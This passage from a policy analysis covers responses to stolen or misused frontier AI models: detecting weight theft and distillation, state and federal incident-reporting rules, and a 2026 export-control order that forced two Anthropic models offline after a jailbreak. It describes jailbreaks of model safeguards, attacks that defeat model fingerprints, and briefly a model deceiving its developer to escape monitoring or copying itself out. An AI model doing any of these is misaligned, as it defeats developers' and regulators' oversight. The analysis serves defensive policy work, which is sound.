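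The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. It warns that a president could use secret rules to favour some companies and punish others. It also accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes a temporary power set out in law, with public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

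Two proposals would write such a power into law. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines such a risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The orders could also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which would close one of the gaps in the June order.

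Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, has almost the same threshold. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) puts the threshold at a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages. The main difference is that, under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to block the model (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell Commerce, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

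Anthropic's draft AI bill angered many safety advocates. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. In June, Anthropic had asked for the government to be given legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted that reply and argued that it missed the bill's central problem. The company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

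Neely makes the better case for a court test, arguing that a rule a judge can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles. He also warns that a company writing its own rule will tend to set a standard it can meet, and that much depends on the meaning of "imminent". That word is especially hard to apply to cyber models. Officials might know that an intruder had a model able to build an exploit overnight, but not which hospital or power company the intruder would attack, or when. A judge could reasonably find the danger serious but not imminent.

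A blocking power could be both fast and subject to court oversight. American intelligence law already lets the attorney general approve some surveillance immediately in an emergency, provided that the government applies to a court within seven days. Similarly, an order from the Commerce Secretary could take effect immediately and lapse after a week unless a judge extended it, which would require stronger evidence than the original order. An intruder would lose access on the first day, and a company blocked for angering the president would get a hearing within days.

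Neither proposal looked close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee in September. That month, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought only a separate Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* later relayed an unconfirmed report that the Senate bill had stalled over disagreements with Anthropic.

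A blocking power would help less with the three losses in this plan than one might expect from the argument over it. It would be most useful when an intruder is in a restricted service and the developer refuses to act. After a theft of weights, blocking the developer's copy could make matters worse, because defenders would lose the model while the thief kept it. An American order also cannot block a student model on a Chinese company's servers.

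The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules have a similar gap. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts unauthorised access to model weights, or exfiltration of them, among "critical safety incidents". The April intruders used Mythos Preview without getting its weights, so their intrusion might not have counted on that ground, and a distillation campaign probably would not either. Congress could fix this by adding unauthorised use of a restricted model and large-scale collection of its answers to the definition. It could also give officials an emergency power to make cloud companies and vendors preserve their records, which would help investigators after any of the three losses without taking anything away from defenders.

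## Confirming a loss, grading it and reporting it

Most alarms about stolen model weights will be false, because thefts are rare and data centres move large files all the time. Officials will therefore make their first decisions before they know whether weights have been stolen, possibly without hearing from the developer. In California, a developer whose weights are stolen must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, and New York will have the same rule from January 2027.

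### From an alarm to an established theft

Network records show how much data left the developer's systems, when, and where it went. Investigators can compare that amount with the size of the weights, although a thief who compresses the file will send less. Access records show which accounts and programs opened the weights and, if the developer encrypts them, who requested the key. Access records matter most when the suspect is an insider, who may be able to take the weights without using the network.

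Intelligence agencies may learn of a theft from the thief's side, by intercepting a conversation or noticing that a group is renting chips for a model it never trained. The best proof is a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. If the thief has not altered the file, its checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) will match the original's.

Several weak signs of theft can be convincing together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year. Its network alarm catches 90% of thefts but also goes off by mistake on 1% of days. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a theft is only about 0.5%. Investigators then find that an account opened the weights for no good reason. This would happen in 80% of thefts and 1% of false alarms, so the chance rises to about 28%. They then receive an intelligence report of a kind expected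 in 40% of thefts and 2% of false alarms, which raises the chance to about 89%.

The calculation only works if the signs are independent. For example, an engineer moving the weights to a new data centre could cause both the network alarm and the unusual access record. A developer also needs complete logs from a site to rule out a theft there.

### Recognising a copy in the wild

If a suspicious model appears in public, investigators can test whether it descends from the stolen one. They can use *model fingerprinting*, which identifies a model by features that survive changes to it. Some fingerprints are planted, such as a secret phrase that produces a set reply, while others occur naturally in the model's weights or answers.

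Tests that compare two models' weights give the strongest evidence of a shared origin. Developers start training from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models should resemble each other only by chance. A copy keeps much of the original's pattern even after further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. It also presents a test designed to work when a thief has disguised a copy by rearranging its internal parts without changing its answers.

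Investigators who can only send questions to a suspect model have to compare its answers with those of the original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tried this on more than 600 models. The test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived really were. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

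Those rates would be a bigger problem in a broad search. If an official tested 10,000 public models, one of them a stolen copy, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false matches. Officials should therefore investigate a match before concluding that the model is stolen.

These results also come mostly from models whose owners were not hiding anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes as a dishonest owner might, and bypassed all ten while keeping the models useful. A thief who never lets outsiders use the model does not need such attacks, because nobody else can query it to check for a fingerprint.

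Distillation is harder to prove, because the student model starts from its own weights and a test for shared origin should come back negative. Similar answers are weak evidence, since both models may have learned from the same public text. Even a Chinese model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from Claude's answers posted online. A developer can plant a faint statistical pattern in its model's wording and look for it in the student, but the rival can weaken the pattern by rewriting the answers before training. Account records remain better evidence of who collected which answers.

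### Who did it, and how sure officials are

*Attribution* means establishing who was responsible. Investigators usually trace an account to a person, then to an organisation and perhaps a government, and each step needs its own evidence. For example, the account data that pointed to Moonshot's senior staff is good evidence against the company but weak evidence about the Chinese state's role. Resellers make even the first steps difficult.

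US intelligence agencies rate the probability of a conclusion separately from their confidence in the evidence. Under their common standard, "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. Confidence can be low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the sources and how well they agree. The September advisory on distillation found that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. If the advisory used "likely" in this sense, there is still a 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know. Companies don't have to follow the standard, so officials should ask for the basis for a developer's "high confidence" before repeating it.

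Officials also have to decide how much evidence to publish. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government often bases sanctions on secret files that hold up in court but reveal little to the public. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the organisations behind distillation campaigns and the sellers of fraudulent accounts, and would require it to report to Congress. Just Security expects this to produce one consistent method and specific findings about each company, in a debate that has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied.

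None of this should hold up defensive work, which does not depend on knowing the culprit.

### Grading the loss

Everyone with a role in the plan uses the severity grade to judge how quickly to act. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a framework from the think tank IAPS in which developers set triggers in advance and rank incidents by potential impact and urgency. For the loss of a dangerous model, impact depends on what the outsider got and how capable the model is, while urgency depends on who has it and whether it is spreading.

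Four grades would probably be enough:

| Grade | Typical case | Who should know, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A rival collects answers about general skills from a public model | The government's distillation contact, within days |
| Serious | An outsider used a restricted model, but the logs show no security work | The lead agency, within 24 hours |
| Severe | A state has the weights and is keeping them to itself, or an intruder has working exploits | The lead agency, CISA and affected software makers, within hours |
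| Critical | Criminals have the weights, or anyone can download them | All of these, plus allies and operators of critical systems, at once |

When officials don't know an answer, they should assume the worst plausible one until records rule it out. Under this rule, they would have first graded the April 2026 intrusion Severe, because the outsiders might have been building exploits. They would have lowered the grade to Serious once the logs showed that the outsiders had asked only for simple websites.

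The grade should also depend on how capable the stolen model is compared with what attackers can already get. The theft of Mythos Preview would have been a disaster in April. By October it would have mattered much less, since anyone could download GLM-5.3. The theft of a much stronger internal model would deserve a higher grade than the one in the table.

Officials should grade a loss by severity alone and record their confidence next to the grade. If they averaged the two, a suspected loss that might be catastrophic could get the same grade as a confirmed but minor one.

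Few governments or developers seem to have agreed on anything like this, even for related emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, studied cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It also found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Theft should be easier to define, because it depends on whether a file was taken. But detecting it has the same weakness, because the developer usually holds the evidence.

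### Acting early or waiting for proof

Suppose that, in the invented theft, the suspicious access record turns up on the first day and the intelligence report six weeks later. Speeding up repairs to critical software costs $1 million a day and, if the theft is real, prevents $5 million a day in damage. This is worth doing once the chance of a theft passes 20%, and on the first day it is already 28%. Waiting for the intelligence report would cost about $17 million on average, even though there was probably no theft.

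A 28% chance is far too low for sanctions, however, so the plan needs several triggers, starting with cheap and reversible steps. Real investigators won't have neat percentages, so the plan should describe the evidence for each:

- After one unexplained alarm, the developer briefly halts outgoing transfers and checks the access records.
- After two independent signs, it preserves everything and tells the government, which starts speeding up repairs.
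- Once there is a recovered copy, or intelligence that supports the developer's own records, officials can consider action against the thief.

The main danger with early triggers is that if every alarm reached a minister, officials would soon stop taking them seriously and might ignore a real one. The developer should therefore handle the first step alone and report to government only how often that step is triggered.

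### What developers must report

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. Under both, unauthorised access to model weights or their exfiltration counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Both also require a report within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this rule does not cover access or exfiltration that has not yet hurt anyone, because it does not meet the definition.

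| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Only after death or injury | Only after death or injury | Yes, for developers that follow the Code of Practice |
| Unauthorised use of a restricted model | No, unless it leads to a catastrophe the law covers | Same as California | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Distillation | Same as for unauthorised use | Same as California | Not named |
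| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 5 days for a serious breach |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

Both states also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined by more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. But a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a stolen model through an attack that caused $2 billion in damage but hurt nobody, the incident might therefore not be reportable. When a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the deception can be reportable before any harm occurs if it materially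 raises catastrophic risk. A model copying itself out might therefore trigger a report in cases where theft by a person would not.

Legislators narrowed these laws on purpose. The original RAISE Act made unauthorised use of a model and unauthorised disclosure of its weights reportable when they raised the risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments limited some incident categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The narrower rules spare developers from reporting minor events but make the reports nearly useless as an early warning of theft.

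Both states also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of total computing. A developer does not have to report if its model is equally capable at hacking but was trained with less computing. California encourages reports about such models, and a state department must reconsider the definition of covered models every year.

New York's deadline suits an emergency better because it starts when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. In the hypothetical theft, a California developer that waited six weeks for proof could take another 15 days to report, even if someone had been hurt by then. New York also makes large developers name three contacts for government inquiries, which takes little effort and makes it much easier for officials to reach someone at night. Both states let developers correct their first report later, so developers have little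 reason to wait until every detail is clear.

Illinois has passed a similar law. Developers will have to tell the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists only "certain" unauthorised access to weights as reportable. The core duties begin in January 2028 and largely match those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

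The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and requires a report without undue delay. The Code of Practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights, with a first report due within five days. Of these texts, only the Code clearly covers a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The Code is not binding, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the Act applies to developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. An American company that follows the Code may therefore have to report a theft to EU authorities even if it does not have to report it to California.

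### Federal plans to override the states

No federal standard for reporting AI incidents existed when the final RAISE Act was signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An executive order in December 2025 had already raised the possibility of the federal government suing states over AI laws it considered too onerous.

Congress has considered several replacements. In June, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden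 state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act would deal with stolen weights better than the state laws it would replace. Developers would report unauthorised access or exfiltration to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department whether or not anyone had been harmed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Help with making a cyber weapon would also count towards catastrophic risk, so the term would cover cases where criminals direct a stolen model themselves.

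The bill's ban on state rules could outlast its federal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing in the bill ties the two together. If a court struck down the duties, the ban could survive and leave no reporting rules. Congress could fix this with one sentence. Until a federal law passes, state offices will receive the reports and may forward them to Washington, but do not have to. A federal plan therefore needs an agreement with each office to pass on urgent reports the same day.

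### Voluntary sharing and the antitrust problem

Much of the information planners need falls outside these duties, so they depend on companies to share it voluntarily. The main federal guide to this sharing is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. It sets out what information companies can send the agency about AI incidents and how the agency will share it.

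The playbook grew out of an exercise with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. Under the exercise's definition, quoted in SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, an incident had to be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior". A careful theft of weights causes no disruption, since the original model keeps working. A government that adopts this kind of definition should explicitly add theft and unauthorised use.

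Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A distiller that Anthropic has caught may be using the same payment cards at OpenAI, so a warning from one company can save another company weeks. But Bloomberg reported in April that the companies shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

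Their worry is reasonable, because rivals that exchange customer lists, prices and usage could use that information to divide up the market. Agreeing to refuse the same reseller could look like a boycott. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept narrow sharing of security information after weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Company lawyers would still have to examine each case, which would take too long during a live campaign.

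Developers can reduce the risk by sharing only details that identify an attack, such as payment details, network addresses and repeated prompts, and not prices or ordinary customers' names. Each company should decide for itself whether to close an account. A neutral organisation could match scrambled identifiers so that companies learn only about accounts they have in common.

Government guidance would help more. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said jointly that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. A Just Security article proposes a similar statement for distillation and other AI security risks, followed by protection in law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability. But it was due to expire on 30 September 2026,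 and Roll Call reported in June that political objections to CISA had helped hold up a long-term renewal. The Act is also a poor fit for distillation, because a distiller may do nothing more technical than buy accounts under false names.

### Why developers delay, and when secrecy helps

A developer that suspects a theft has several reasons to wait before reporting it. The alarm is probably false, and a report could frighten customers, invite lawsuits or lead the government to suspend its service. Its lawyers may worry that an early report will look like an admission. Governments can reduce the delay by promising not to use a prompt report as the sole basis for punishment, and by keeping the report confidential. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

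Officials should also be able to learn of a loss from sources other than the company's own report. Members of the public can file reports in both California and New York. California also protects employees who report dangers, but New York's RAISE Act has no such protections, according to Davis Polk. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers, which would be especially useful when a company's managers are withholding information.

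Delaying public disclosure of a theft can be justified. A thief who does not know about the investigation may keep using the same machines, and an announcement could expose an intelligence source. Software makers also need time to prepare fixes before attackers learn which flaws matter. Large publicly traded developers have less freedom to delay, because American securities rules require them to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

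Secrecy should not extend to the people who can limit the damage, though it may have when officials suspected China-linked use of Mythos. The plan should list who must know at each grade of loss and set a date, perhaps two weeks ahead, when secrecy ends unless a named official renews it. Officials should end it sooner if attackers start using the stolen model, because potential victims would then learn more from an announcement than the thief would.

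## Ordering a model offline

If a developer refuses to suspend a dangerous model, a government can try to force it to. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline worldwide within five hours. An order like this can cut off an intruder or interrupt a distillation campaign, but it does not stop a thief from using weights they have already copied, and defenders also lose access to the model.

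### Eighteen days in June

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
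| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the cyber safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

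Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut out everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

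Officials had already lost some trust in Anthropic. Weeks earlier they had approved a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, for access to Mythos. Anthropic later added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials first threatened export controls during the resulting dispute. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off a telecoms firm when officials asked, and that the threat had not been needed.

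### How export law reached a model that stayed in America

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Most controls come from published lists and rules, which take time to write. The department can act much faster with an *"is informed" letter*, which it sends privately to notify one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once. The rule that Lutnick cited allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send one when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military intelligence work in China, Russia or certain other countries.

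The order applied inside the United States because of the rule on *deemed exports*. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Under the order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let an Indian engineer on a work visa use Fable 5 in its San Francisco office.

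Lawyers disagree about whether using a model counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the employees who handle them. Some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build equipment for cyberattacks. Remote access fits least well. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

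Commerce could argue that access transfers the technology, because a user might distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet BIS does not treat sharing that form as a deemed export. Distillation has a much longer record of use against American models than this comparison with software suggests. Even so, the risk would more easily justify limits on customers who collect answers in bulk than a ban on every foreign user.

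The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with its stated purpose. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence use in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but he also barred the British and the Japanese. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". One company that used the models sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

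Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June letter as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce had sent earlier "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the June letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world and a product that had been on open sale.

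### Whether the evidence justified the order

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Amazon's method could make a cyberweapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. The officials would lift the order once Anthropic had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

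Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others broadly agreed. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that other public models could do similar work. CAISI, Commerce's own testing centre, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them and, by Anthropic's account, judged both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is right, Amazon's finding was poor evidence for shutting the model down worldwide.

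Officials had better reason to worry about what might come next. On the day of the launch, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the institute's team got harmful answers within a few hours. After two more days of testing, the model would sometimes take several harmful steps in a row. It is unclear whether these findings influenced the order.

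The administration's motives are also disputed. It had been fighting Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that fight. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed Anthropic, saying it had described its product as a munition until a government believed it.

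In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but "is informed" letters do not need their approval. Commerce can therefore act within hours, but nobody outside the department has to check the evidence.

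Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked for that evidence. Their twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) included whether other public models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access. A government should be able to answer both of these questions before it sends such an order.

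### Setting the terms of an order in advance

A government should base the decision on how much the model adds to what attackers can do without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers could do $20 million of damage a day with a jailbroken model and $18 million with the next best public one. Shutting down the jailbroken model would prevent only $2 million of damage a day. If the shutdown also cost defenders $5 million a day by delaying repairs, it would do more harm than good. But if attackers could do only $4 million of damage a day with the next best model, the shutdown would prevent $16 million a day, far more than defenders would lose.

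Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June, so a government team with tests ready could probably check such a claim within a day. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate jailbreaks on how far they go beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. The criteria are sensible, but officials should decide what score justifies a shutdown, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to.

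Herrera and Nolan report that Commerce set a 90-minute deadline before it imposed the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the 90 minutes as Anthropic's time to comply with the letter. Either way, 90 minutes was too short to repair a safeguard or warn customers whose software called the model automatically.

An intruder using a restricted model justifies an immediate cut-off. A deadline of one to three days would be more reasonable for a jailbreak that nobody is known to have used in an attack, and the developer could block the riskiest requests until then. Officials could ask a developer to send cyber requests to a weaker model before ordering it to shut down the stronger one. Anthropic had such a model available, since its less capable Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout.

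An overly harsh response could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Amazon told Anthropic about a flaw, and within days Amazon's own staff and customers had lost access to the model. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about the company having "snitched". A plan should therefore commit the government to having a reported jailbreak tested before ordering the model offline, unless attackers are already using it.

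The order was wrong to restrict access by nationality. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using a jailbroken Fable 5 while barring a British hospital from using the model to repair its systems. It also barred Anthropic's foreign staff, who probably included some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and excluded Britain's AI Security Institute, which *The Once And Future Fable #3* calls a key partner in keeping the company's models safe.

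The letter of 26 June dealt with this better. Lutnick exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A developer can check whether an account belongs to a named organisation much more easily than it can check every user's passport. An order should also name the cloud companies and resellers that offer the model, so they don't have to work out whether it applies to them.

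The first exemptions for defenders took two weeks and covered only American institutions. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

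The government had approved 111 organisations only weeks before, so it could have exempted most of them on the first evening. A plan should include an up-to-date list of such organisations, with hospitals, utilities and the makers of widely used software near the top. Officials should agree on the foreign entries with allies in advance. If the emergency is an intrusion through one of these organisations, officials should suspend its exemption until investigators have cleared it.

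**Restoring service.** Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers this standard unattainable, and a developer told to meet it could stay shut down indefinitely. The parties settled instead on a new filter, which Anthropic trained and CAISI tested. It blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases.

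The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, had warned that trying to fix the problem would only weaken the model for defenders. A plan should therefore set a limit on wrongly blocked requests as well as a target for blocked attacks. It should also specify who runs the tests and how soon officials must decide after receiving the results.

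**Appeal.** Anthropic had no formal way to contest the order quickly, and one of its customers filed the lawsuit of 23 June. In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls in return for promises to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that he reserved the right to bring the controls back but did not set out any criteria or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

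Ordinary litigation is too slow to help with an order that lasts 18 days. Even without a new law providing for quick court review, Commerce could replace "until further notice" in Lutnick's letter with an expiry date. To renew the order, officials would have to look at the evidence again and give the company their reasons in writing.

Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process for testing models. He is probably right that the June order makes companies more likely to cooperate. But a developer that cannot predict what will trigger an order may keep quiet about its problems, and a government planning for theft or intrusion needs developers to report them early.

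### When the government depends on the same model

NSPM-11 tells agencies to stop suppliers from disabling national security systems without approval. A week after it was issued, an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department led a company to disable two models in an evening. These letters don't need the Defense Department's approval, so Commerce could in principle cut off a model in use during a military operation without asking the commanders who rely on it.

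A contractor in that position could break export law by leaving the service on or breach its contract by turning it off. This conflict may have done little harm in June, since the Pentagon had formally barred the military from using Anthropic's models months earlier. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) includes government agencies among the institutions that gained access on 26 June, so some agencies apparently also had to wait for permission.

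The simplest solution is for the order to exempt copies that the government runs, unless the intruder is in one of them. Officials would also need to call a named defence official before sending the order. That official would have perhaps an hour to object, which would give an intruder at most an extra hour. Contracts signed under NSPM-11 should treat a lawful emergency order as the government's approval, so that a company can comply without breaching them.

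### What an order can do in each scenario

An order works best against unauthorised access, but even there it is rarely the best tool, because the developer can usually close the intruder's account, as Anthropic reportedly did with the telecoms firm. A full shutdown makes sense when the developer refuses to act or when nobody can tell which accounts the intruder controls. It could also protect a secret source, because officials would not have to reveal which user they suspect.

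That might explain the June order if, as Albergotti reported, officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. But Lutnick named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. If the group had been using Mythos Preview, which came out in April, the order would not by itself have ended the group's access. A confidential request to search the logs and close the group's accounts would have addressed the suspicion more directly.

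A shutdown stops distillation through every disguised account at once, which closing accounts one by one cannot do. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February come to about 178,000 a day if the campaigns lasted three months. At that rate, an 18-day shutdown would prevent about 3.2 million exchanges, unless the distillers switched to another model. In June they could easily have switched to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8.

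The shutdown may also have done little to protect Fable 5. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, as American agencies say, it must have collected them in the three days before the order or after service resumed. Shutting down a public model to gain two or three weeks is hard to justify. Shutting down a restricted model would be easier to justify if someone were collecting long records of exploit-building from it, because far fewer people would lose access and the answers would be much more dangerous.

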